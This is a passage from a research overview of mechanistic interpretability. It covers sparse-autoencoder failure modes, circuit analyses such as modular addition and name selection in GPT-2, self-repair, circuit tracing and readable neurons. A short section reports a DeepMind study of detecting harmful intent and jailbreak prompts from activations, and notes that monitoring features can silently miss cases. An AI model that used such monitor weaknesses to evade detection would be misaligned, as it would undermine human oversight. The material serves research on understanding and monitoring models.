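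Some of the loss is avoidable. The modified SAE in the table sets aside the direction in which activations vary most, applies the dictionary to the rest, and then adds that direction back. This made little difference to Pythia-70M but removed 44% of the added loss in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* instead adjusts the model to work better with its dictionary, so the dictionary describes a slightly different model from the one researchers set out to explain.

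A dictionary can also fail because its labels are poor. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" would score well on a common test because it covers every case where the feature is active, even though it also covers many where it isn't. The researchers also ran GPT-2 small on activations generated from simple explanations based on token patterns. These explanations accounted for more of the model than pairs of adjacent tokens would, but that is a weak baseline. They acknowledge that many features in their GPT-4 dictionary do not yet have a single clear meaning.

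### Dark matter

Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues found that their error curves fitted much better with a constant term, an amount of error that would remain however large the dictionary became. Features that a smaller dictionary had no room for would not explain this remaining error, because a larger dictionary would eventually capture them. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or plain noise.

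In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict each SAE's error from the original activation, using only weighted sums of its components. They used about 247,000 activations from each of several models in the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. This method can reveal missing features. If a dictionary has no entry for dates, its error on every date will contain the missing "date" direction, and a weighted sum can predict how much of it is there.

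About half of the error was predictable in this way, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% among the SAEs. The size of the error was even more predictable. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so an engineer could predict where a large dictionary would do badly without training it.

The unpredictable half of the error is the greater obstacle to a complete account. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude with the same number of active entries. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each half of one dictionary's error. The SAE for the unpredictable half left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable half, and its entries were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small and come from a single starting dictionary, but they fit the view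 that the unpredictable half contains fewer undiscovered features. This half also increased the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise.

A slower, more careful search for the best active entries reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Dictionaries from earlier parts of the network worked slightly better and predicted up to about 10% of the total error. Engels and colleagues conclude that researchers need better dictionaries, and that bigger ones may not be enough.

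Wes Gurnee's *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (2024) found that replacing an activation with its dictionary reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. The experiment used dictionaries for the residual stream of GPT-2 small and 2 million tokens of text. Gurnee measured the change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens because loss depends only on the probability of the correct one. A model could keep the same loss while favouring completely different wrong answers.

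Gurnee's finding that SAE errors do more damage than random steps is probably due more to how unusual random steps are than to a special tendency of SAEs to miss what matters most to the model. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, a random step is nearly at right angles to any particular direction that later layers read, so it may barely affect them. An SAE's error is more likely to lie along directions that the model uses. Even if the SAE has found the right features and only slightly misjudged their strengths, its errors should do more damage than random ones. Later experiments support this explanation: according to Engels and colleagues, the effect disappeared when other researchers replaced the random steps with steps along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors do still harm the model, however.

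### Missing, split and absorbed features

Dictionaries learn common features first. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but their 34-million-entry dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the dictionary's entries were alive, meaning that they became active at least once in 10 million tokens. Better training methods reduced the share of dead entries to 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary, but Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

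Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers use artificial data to find out how many a dictionary misses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 artificial features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each sparse autoencoder (SAE) 3,200 entries and the correct sparsity target. In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

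This test used 32 times as many features as dimensions, whereas Conjecture's encouraging 2022 test used only twice as many. It was a severe test because 20 active features in 100 dimensions interfere with one another considerably. Even so, when all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the other types recovered only three out of 3,200. So the choice of method can matter enormously, and the variance explained is a poor guide to whether a method has failed.

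Larger dictionaries also divide single features from smaller ones into several, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues' smaller dictionary had one feature for base64, while a larger one had three. One of these responded mainly to digits and another to letters. The third puzzled the team until they found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Splitting makes it hard to say how many features a model has, but here it revealed a distinction the team had not thought to look for.

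Absorption is more harmful, because it makes a label wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Chanin and colleagues described it in *A is for Absorption*, using features for the first letter of a word. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for words that begin with "s" and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the sparsity penalty favours one active entry over two, as it did with the "French date" entry. Training therefore pushes the "short" entry to include the first-letter information, and the "s" entry stays inactive on that word. A person would see an entry that responds to "snake", "sugar" and "seven", label it "begins with s", and not notice the exception.

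The same could happen with an entry that a developer uses to watch for something dangerous. More training data may make absorption worse. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the measured absorption rate was about 11% for the dictionary trained on the least data and 34% for the one trained on the most, while loss recovered was about 97% for both. These dictionaries had nearly 2,000 active entries at a time, so the exact rates may not apply to sparser ones.

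Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption. They contain small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, and each small dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself, so a general feature is less likely to be absorbed into specific ones. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, Matryoshka SAEs recovered slightly more features of medium frequency than other types did, but missed some of the most common ones.

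### Is there one correct dictionary?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested some researchers' hope that SAEs would find canonical units, a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. First they moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace similar existing entries, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. Then they trained an SAE on another dictionary's directions instead of on the model's activations, and it broke many entries into simpler parts. An entry for Einstein, for example, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

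This is good evidence against a unique list, but it doesn't make the Einstein entry wrong. A model that stores facts about Einstein needs some way to distinguish him from other famous German scientists. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for canonical units by other methods or choose whichever dictionary size suits their task.

Different parts of a model may need different units. For example, a model might represent 1,000 cities in a 50-dimensional space, where the dimensions are properties such as size and warmth. One circuit looks up a city's mayor, and another works out whether visitors will need a coat. If the dictionary lists cities, the mayor circuit is simple but the coat circuit seems to depend on 1,000 separate entries, whereas if it lists properties, the coat circuit is simple but the mayor circuit depends on 50. Including both lists doesn't help, because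 each already accounts for the whole activation. The SAE would have to reduce the strengths in both, and they would no longer match the numbers that the circuits use. Nobody knows how common this is in real models, but if it is common, no dictionary of activations could be right for every circuit.

Dictionaries also differ when researchers repeat the training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. Bricken and colleagues had found much better agreement in their one-layer model, using an older type of SAE with a size penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found this older type more consistent on a real model than TopK, the type that did best on Korznikov and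 colleagues' artificial data.

Features that two dictionaries don't share may still be real. If a model has many millions of features, two dictionaries of 131,000 entries could each find a different, correct selection. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of what the model uses. Researchers therefore can't conclude that a feature is absent from the model just because one dictionary lacks it.

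### Dictionaries of random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a dictionary of its activations shouldn't reveal any learned concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model labelled a sample of 100 entries from each SAE, then used the labels to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a passage.

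For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the team fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell almost to chance. The two versions were easier to tell apart in small models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

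Entries from a random network can be interpretable because the network still converts the same word into a similar vector each time. An entry that is active whenever "river" appears would have an accurate label, even though the network has learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random networks usually responded to one token or very few. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as you'd expect if they represent more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs capture nothing a network learned in training, only that the average interpretability score doesn't measure it. They also cite a study of models trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

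Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries for Gemma-2-2B, with some parts kept random. In the version that performed best, each entry started in a random direction and could move only a limited distance from it. This version explained 79% of the variance and scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 85% and 0.90 for a normal SAE. It matched the normal SAE on a test of causal editing, in which researchers try to change one fact, such as the country that Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

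This baseline is less random than it sounds, because its entries could still learn a good deal. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, which still allows an overlap of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. Random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. The stricter baseline, whose directions never moved, explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, against roughly 0.73 for a normal SAE. Even so, these fixed random directions matched the normal SAE in one test of whether a single entry could identify a concept. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs.

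### A practical test at Google DeepMind

Because these scores are unreliable, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests from a model's activations. They reported the results in March 2025 in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of all the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. A probe can learn accidental patterns in its examples, so the team hoped that a detector built from a few meaningful dictionary entries would work better on unfamiliar requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

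The simple probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even in unfamiliar kinds of request. No single dictionary entry could detect it adequately, and a detector that combined several entries did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the SAE-based detectors and the probe. Probes also did worse when the team trained them on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, which suggests that the dictionary had discarded information relevant to harmful intent. The team decided to give research on SAEs a lower priority.

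A single task isn't enough to support a general conclusion, but a broader comparison found a similar result. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE-based probes with ordinary ones on 113 datasets, including cases with few examples or wrong labels, where they expected SAEs to help. The SAE-based probes sometimes did better on individual datasets but had no consistent advantage.

However, a probe needs labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones, and that this explains why SAEs can do poorly in tests like DeepMind's and still be useful. The DeepMind team also still considered SAEs useful for exploration, such as finding unexpected patterns in a dataset. A dictionary can be useful for exploration even if it misses most of a model's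 features, as long as researchers intervene on the model to check the features the dictionary does find.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found that transcoders, an alternative to the standard SAE, have significantly more interpretable features. Adding a direct linear path from input to output reduced the error further without making the features harder to interpret.

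## Can the parts be assembled into algorithms?

Researchers have written down the algorithm that at least one small trained network runs, and it accounts for almost everything the network does. The network adds whole numbers on a clock with 113 hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and about 226,000 weights on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. After a long period of memorising, it learned to do the rest correctly.

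### Addition on a clock

On this clock the count returns to 0 after 112, so 70 + 60 is 17. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles with trigonometry, whereas a programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum exceeded 112.

For a chosen frequency k, the number a has the angle w × a, where w is 360° × k/113. The network's first weights act as a table that lists the sine and cosine of this angle for every number. The attention heads and neurons then combine the entries for a and b:

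cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer scores highest.

With k = 14, the number 70 has an angle of 242.1° and 60 has an angle of 156.1°. The first formula gives (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.786, and the second gives 0.618. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is the angle of 17, so 17 scores 1. But the angle of 25 is only 3.2° away, so 25 scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to separate the two numbers reliably. The network separates them by using five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At k = 35, the angle of 25 is 172° away from the angle of 17, and 25 scores −0.99.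 If all five frequencies count equally, 17 has a total of 5 and 25 has a total of about 1.4.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. Sums of these five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously hurt the network's performance. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output seems to be noise rather than another mechanism. Anyone who has read the formulas could write the program by hand, which was Bushnaq's test of a full interpretation.

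Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues track progress in training that accuracy alone would not have shown. The network's accuracy on unseen sums improved suddenly after about 10,000 passes through the data, a pattern called grokking. By measuring how much the network relied on the five frequencies, they found that the trigonometric mechanism had been growing steadily since about pass 1,400. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers that were still interfering.

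Other networks use related methods. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the algorithm from clock arithmetic to other operations, such as combining two reorderings of five objects. The trained networks consistently used the general algorithm, but the random starting weights affected which versions of its building blocks each network learned, and how many, so an explanation of one network didn't fully describe another trained the same way. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that does sums on pictures of numbers. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers had found quite different mechanisms after changing the training settings.

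Clock multiplication seemed for some time to involve a messier algorithm, because every frequency appeared to matter. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of mathematical tool. On a clock with seven hours, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3: 2 is 3<sup>2</sup> and 6 is 3<sup>3</sup>. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents to get 3<sup>5</sup>, which is 5, the right answer. When the analysis orders numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies matter and the network turns out to be doing addition again. Researchers needed the right idea first, as with the adder in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, and nobody knows which ideas are missing for a network that writes English.

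### Twenty-six heads to find a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain a simple behaviour in a real language model, GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads and about 124 million weights. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". On sentences like this, it gives the correct name a higher score than the other name 99.3% of the time. The difference averages 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable.

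A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found attention heads that do much the same:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They look back to the first one and record where it was.
- S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers other heads away from "John". (S stands for the subject of the sentence.)
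- Name-mover heads, also at the end, look back at the names and copy the one they attend to most, which is now "Mary".

The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some of those not yet described detect the repeated name by a second route, and two make the correct answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" instead of the name itself, like a pointer in a program, and a list of features could not provide a finding this specific.

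The team tested the circuit with two kinds of ablation. Removing part of the circuit shows whether the model needs that part, and removing everything outside the circuit shows whether the circuit is sufficient. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This preserves information those sentences share, such as where a name should come, but removes information about which name occurs twice. Setting the output to zero would be cruder, because later parts of the model may depend on its usual level.

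With all the other heads removed in this way, the circuit kept 87% of the model's score. But the test left in place every MLP block, the part of each layer that contains the ordinary neurons. Removing any one of these blocks except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first destroyed the ability. The circuit's 87% score therefore depends on many neurons that nobody has explained.

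The circuit did lead to a useful prediction. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When the team added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do in the altered sentences.

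### When the rest of the network compensates

Ablation is easy to interpret only if the rest of the network behaves as it did before. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, expecting the circuit to fail, the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, although some had behaved quite differently while the name movers were intact.

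The backups create the same problem in a real model as the two pairs of neurons did in the small "exclusive or" network, where either pair was sufficient alone. A simpler circuit without backups or negative heads matched the intact model even more closely than the full circuit did, so the ordinary test could not show that parts were missing. Wang and colleagues therefore also required the circuit and the model to behave alike after losing the same parts. The full circuit passed when they removed parts at random or one class at a time, but when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found some for which the circuit's and model's scores differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original score.

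Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a part's direct contribution to the output with the effect of removing it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had developed backup parts because it was trained with dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-weight model trained without dropout, which ruled out dropout as the general explanation. They removed each attention layer in turn while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. For the middle layers, changes elsewhere in the model compensated for about 70% of the lost score.

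Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. Some came from late MLP blocks that normally suppress the favoured answer but suppressed it less when the layer promoting it was removed.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary training text. Self-repair was common, but its extent varied by token. The model might compensate almost fully for a missing head on one token and hardly at all on another, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

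They attribute perhaps 30% of the effect to rescaling, which involves no backup. Before calculating its scores, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head that pushes in the same direction as the other parts makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15 and one head supplies 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5. If the rescaling then amplifies everything by 2%, the score becomes 14.79, and a loss of 0.5 looks like a loss of 0.21.

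*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that self-repair is mostly an illusion of this general kind. It proposes that the parts that seem to respond to damage are counterweights, which oppose a signal whether or not anyone interferes with it. If a counterweight always cancels 40% of a signal, removing the signal also removes the cancellation, which looks like a repair. The paper predicts that a part's response should follow a straight line as researchers vary the strength of the signal, and this held for 68 of the 81 directions examined in four models from different families.

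This would help interpretation, because researchers could measure the slope of such a line and correct for it. But the result comes from one task, and Rushing and Nanda had found the phenomenon too noisy to expect a single explanation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead removes the main circuit, looks for parts that have become important as a result, and adds them to the explanation. The explanation then covers both what the model does normally and what it does when damaged. This is more thorough, but a large model has too many possible combinations of damage to check them all.

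### Circuit tracing

An attention head in a large model plays many unrelated roles, so an explanation made of whole heads soon becomes unclear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds circuits from dictionary features instead. The team developed the method at Anthropic on a small 18-layer model, and a companion study applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported, among other findings, that Haiku plans rhymes in advance.

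The method starts with a transcoder, which predicts an MLP block's output from its input and can therefore replace the block. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Otherwise, a feature that persists through ten layers might appear as ten features, each activating the next. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features.

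Next they replaced all the MLP blocks with the transcoder, left the attention layers unchanged, and called the result a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the replacement is clearly a different and worse model, because small errors in early layers grow in later layers.

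To study a single prompt, the team therefore corrects the replacement. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values in the original model. The corrected replacement reproduces the original's output exactly, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right. The corrections appear in the results as error nodes, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained.

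The last step is to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. Because the team has frozen everything else that could make the relationship nonlinear, one feature's influence on another is its activation times the weight of the connection between them. If a "Michael Jordan" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "basketball" feature, it contributes 2. If another feature contributes 1 and an error node contributes 0.5, the basketball feature receives 3.5 in total, and one-seventh of that is unexplained.

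Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and keeps about 80% of the behaviour the graph explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections remain. People then label the features and group similar ones by hand, because no automatic grouping worked well enough.

The graph for "36+59=" in Haiku shows that a language model can do arithmetic very differently from the clock network. One path calculates roughly how large the sum is, giving something near 92. Another uses what amounts to a memorised table to work out that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. To test this, the team reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", and the model output 98, which is the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should give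 92, but the model output 91. Results on other prompts also generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show which information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. This would be a serious omission in the task with Mary and John, where the S-inhibition heads work by changing which tokens the name movers attend to. The graph would take the resulting attention pattern as given, so it could show "Mary" moving to the end of the sentence without explaining why "John" did not. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in one of their own examples, where the word "National" barely affects the graph for an acronym that depends on it. Their experiments on features also hold the attention patterns fixed, so the experiments can't reveal the missing steps.

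A graph also describes only one prompt. To find connections that apply to every prompt, researchers can read the weights between features directly, but many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect in practice. Weighting the connections by how often both features are active makes them easier to read, but the result then depends heavily on the text used to measure that activity.

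Knowledge Atlas, a third-party summary of Anthropic's work, reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts and are hard to read when a feature prevents an output. That success rate is useful for exploring a model, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that the model contains no dangerous mechanism, especially since the prompts on which the graphs failed may be the ones with the most unusual computations.

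Anthropic released its tools for other researchers, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later published replications and extensions by people from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. In a particularly informative check, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. The resulting replacement model predicted 59% of tokens correctly. Goodfire then traced a behaviour that others had already explained by looking at neurons. After "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small favours two-digit numbers larger than 11.

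The earlier work had found neurons that promote higher numbers when the starting year is later. Goodfire found features that respond to large numbers in many kinds of text, but several promoted much the same years regardless of the starting year. One could promote 62 even when the war began in '90. Goodfire had chosen its features using a single starting year, which may explain part of the mismatch. The mismatch may also arise because a transcoder can imitate a block's output while dividing the computation differently from the neurons it replaces.

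### Training networks with fewer connections

In November 2025, Leo Gao and others at OpenAI described a way to make a transformer easier to understand before studying it. They train it with most of its weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Some people suspect that sparse wiring makes brains easier to interpret, and if so, it should help with transformers too.

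Sparsity does seem to help considerably. Gao reports circuits of only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (the individual numbers that an attention head handles) for behaviours roughly as complicated as choosing between Mary and John. GPT-2 small's circuit for that choice has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, before counting any neurons. Many of the sparse circuits are simple enough for a person to understand fully in a day.

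Gao's team also used a slightly stricter ablation test. They replaced activations in the rest of the network with averages over all the training text. Wang and colleagues had averaged over sentences with the same grammar, which gave the circuit some information it did not have to compute. The new test is still weaker than causal scrubbing.

The method has two limitations. First, a network without most of its connections is less capable for the same effort, and Gao accepts that the method can't reach frontier models by itself. He hopes for a fully interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, whose recurring patterns might make the next model easier to interpret. Second, the circuits come from new networks trained for the purpose, so they show that a network can do a task in a readable way, but not that an existing model does it that way.

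One proposed remedy is to train "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one for a narrow range of text. The bridges would also need testing, for much the same reason as transcoders do. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits, which are often very clear.

### Splitting the weights

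Parameter decomposition splits an existing network's weights, rather than its activations, into components that add up to the original weights. The components are chosen so that each one is simple and only a few matter for any given input.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the idea. Suppose its first output is 3 times the first input plus the second, and its second output is the first input plus 3 times the second. All four weights are in use, and none has an obvious meaning. But the same layer is the sum of two simpler ones:

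| Component | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the inputs | 2 × (first + second) | 2 × (first + second) |
| Difference of the inputs | first − second | second − first |

For the input (1, 1), the layer outputs (4, 4), all from the first component. For (1, −1), it outputs (2, −2), all from the second. If the layer receives only these two kinds of input, deleting the unused component for each input doesn't change the output.

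Unlike dictionary entries, the components are pieces of the computation itself, and they need no error nodes because they have to add up to the actual weights. Since only a few components should matter at once, a strict test is to delete the supposedly inactive ones and see whether the output changes. But a person still has to work out what each component is for, and finding the right division of billions of weights is much harder than dividing four. The first demonstrations used toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew.

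### Size, coverage and strictness

The results so far are difficult to put on one scale, because each percentage measures something different.

| Work | Network | Share of behaviour explained | Test of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition (Nanda and colleagues) | One layer, about 226,000 weights | 95% of the variance in output scores, on the only task it has | Replace neurons with formulas; delete everything outside the five frequencies |
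| Choosing a name (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-2 small, about 124 million weights | 87% of the score on one kind of sentence, with all MLP blocks left in place | Replace other heads with averages from similar sentences; fails the hardest search for missing parts |
| Circuit tracing (Ameisen and colleagues) | An 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Same next token for 50% of prompts in the 18-layer model; useful graphs for about 25% of prompts | Change features and check the effects, with attention patterns frozen |
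| Weight-sparse training (Gao and others) | Small models trained for the purpose | A handful of simple behaviours | Replace everything outside the circuit with averages from all training text |

For networks trained for ordinary use, the explanations cover less and the tests are less strict. This is partly because nobody can run a language model on every possible text, whereas Nanda and colleagues could try every possible sum. Even a strict test of a language model would cover only a sample.

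The tasks also differ in kind. Clock addition has one short rule, and once researchers had found it, there was little else in the network to explain. Even for 36 + 59, one of the simplest tasks it performs, Haiku combines a rough estimate with a memorised table. If most of a language model's abilities combine separate methods like this, researchers could explain every ability correctly and still not have a short algorithm for the whole model.

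## Are single neurons more readable than researchers believed?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and transcoders to replace a network's neurons with learned features because they concluded that many neurons mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, who helped establish that view, now thinks it was largely a misreading. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that people can understand most neurons in modern language models directly. If so, researchers could study a network without training a second one to separate its concepts.

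### The cat and car neuron

The most famous mixed neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image recogniser that Google built in 2014. A 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote used it as a textbook case of polysemanticity because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation for this mixed response was superposition.

When Cammarata looked at the images again for one thing they might have in common, he saw almost at once that it was a V shape. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle are both pointed. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it responds to V-shaped flames, and Hindustan Times reports that a dobermann's face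 and a snail's shell leave it inactive. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

"V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it also covers the pool table and the train, but it may be incomplete. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. A pure V detector should respond as strongly to a V drawn in chalk as to a cat. If it responds much more strongly to the cat, we also need to know about cats to predict the neuron's activity.

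### Recursive generalization

Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. As a neuron learns, it develops new meanings, each extending one it already has. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily mistake its meanings for an arbitrary mixture.

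Training might produce such a chain by extending a neuron to inputs that call for the same predictions. Once a neuron responds to "diy", for example, later layers can use it to predict words about tools and home repairs. "Do it yourself" calls for the same predictions, so a small change that makes the neuron respond to that phrase too would improve the model without using another neuron. Under superposition, by contrast, two meanings share a neuron only because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere.

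Some neurons that seem to respond to several unrelated things turn out to respond to one when the researcher reads the text more carefully. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses containing base64 strings. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too. Other neurons represent things people have no word for. One tracks the righteousness people feel when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Cammarata says neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common.

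He therefore recommends trying to describe a neuron without naming groups of objects. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an article by Dean Ball in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes him comparing neurons to control flow, the part of a program that determines which steps run next. Ball illustrates the change of perspective with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, racing bicycle parts, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin, all of which are made in Italy. The example also suggests a danger, because a clever person can find something in common among almost any eight things.

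The essay's second line of evidence depends less on cleverness. Early researchers found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, the way the layers fit together. Engineers have since corrected these flaws to help deep layers learn. With those corrections and the same model size and training data, he finds that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If the mixing went away without more neurons, a shortage of neurons can't have been its main cause.

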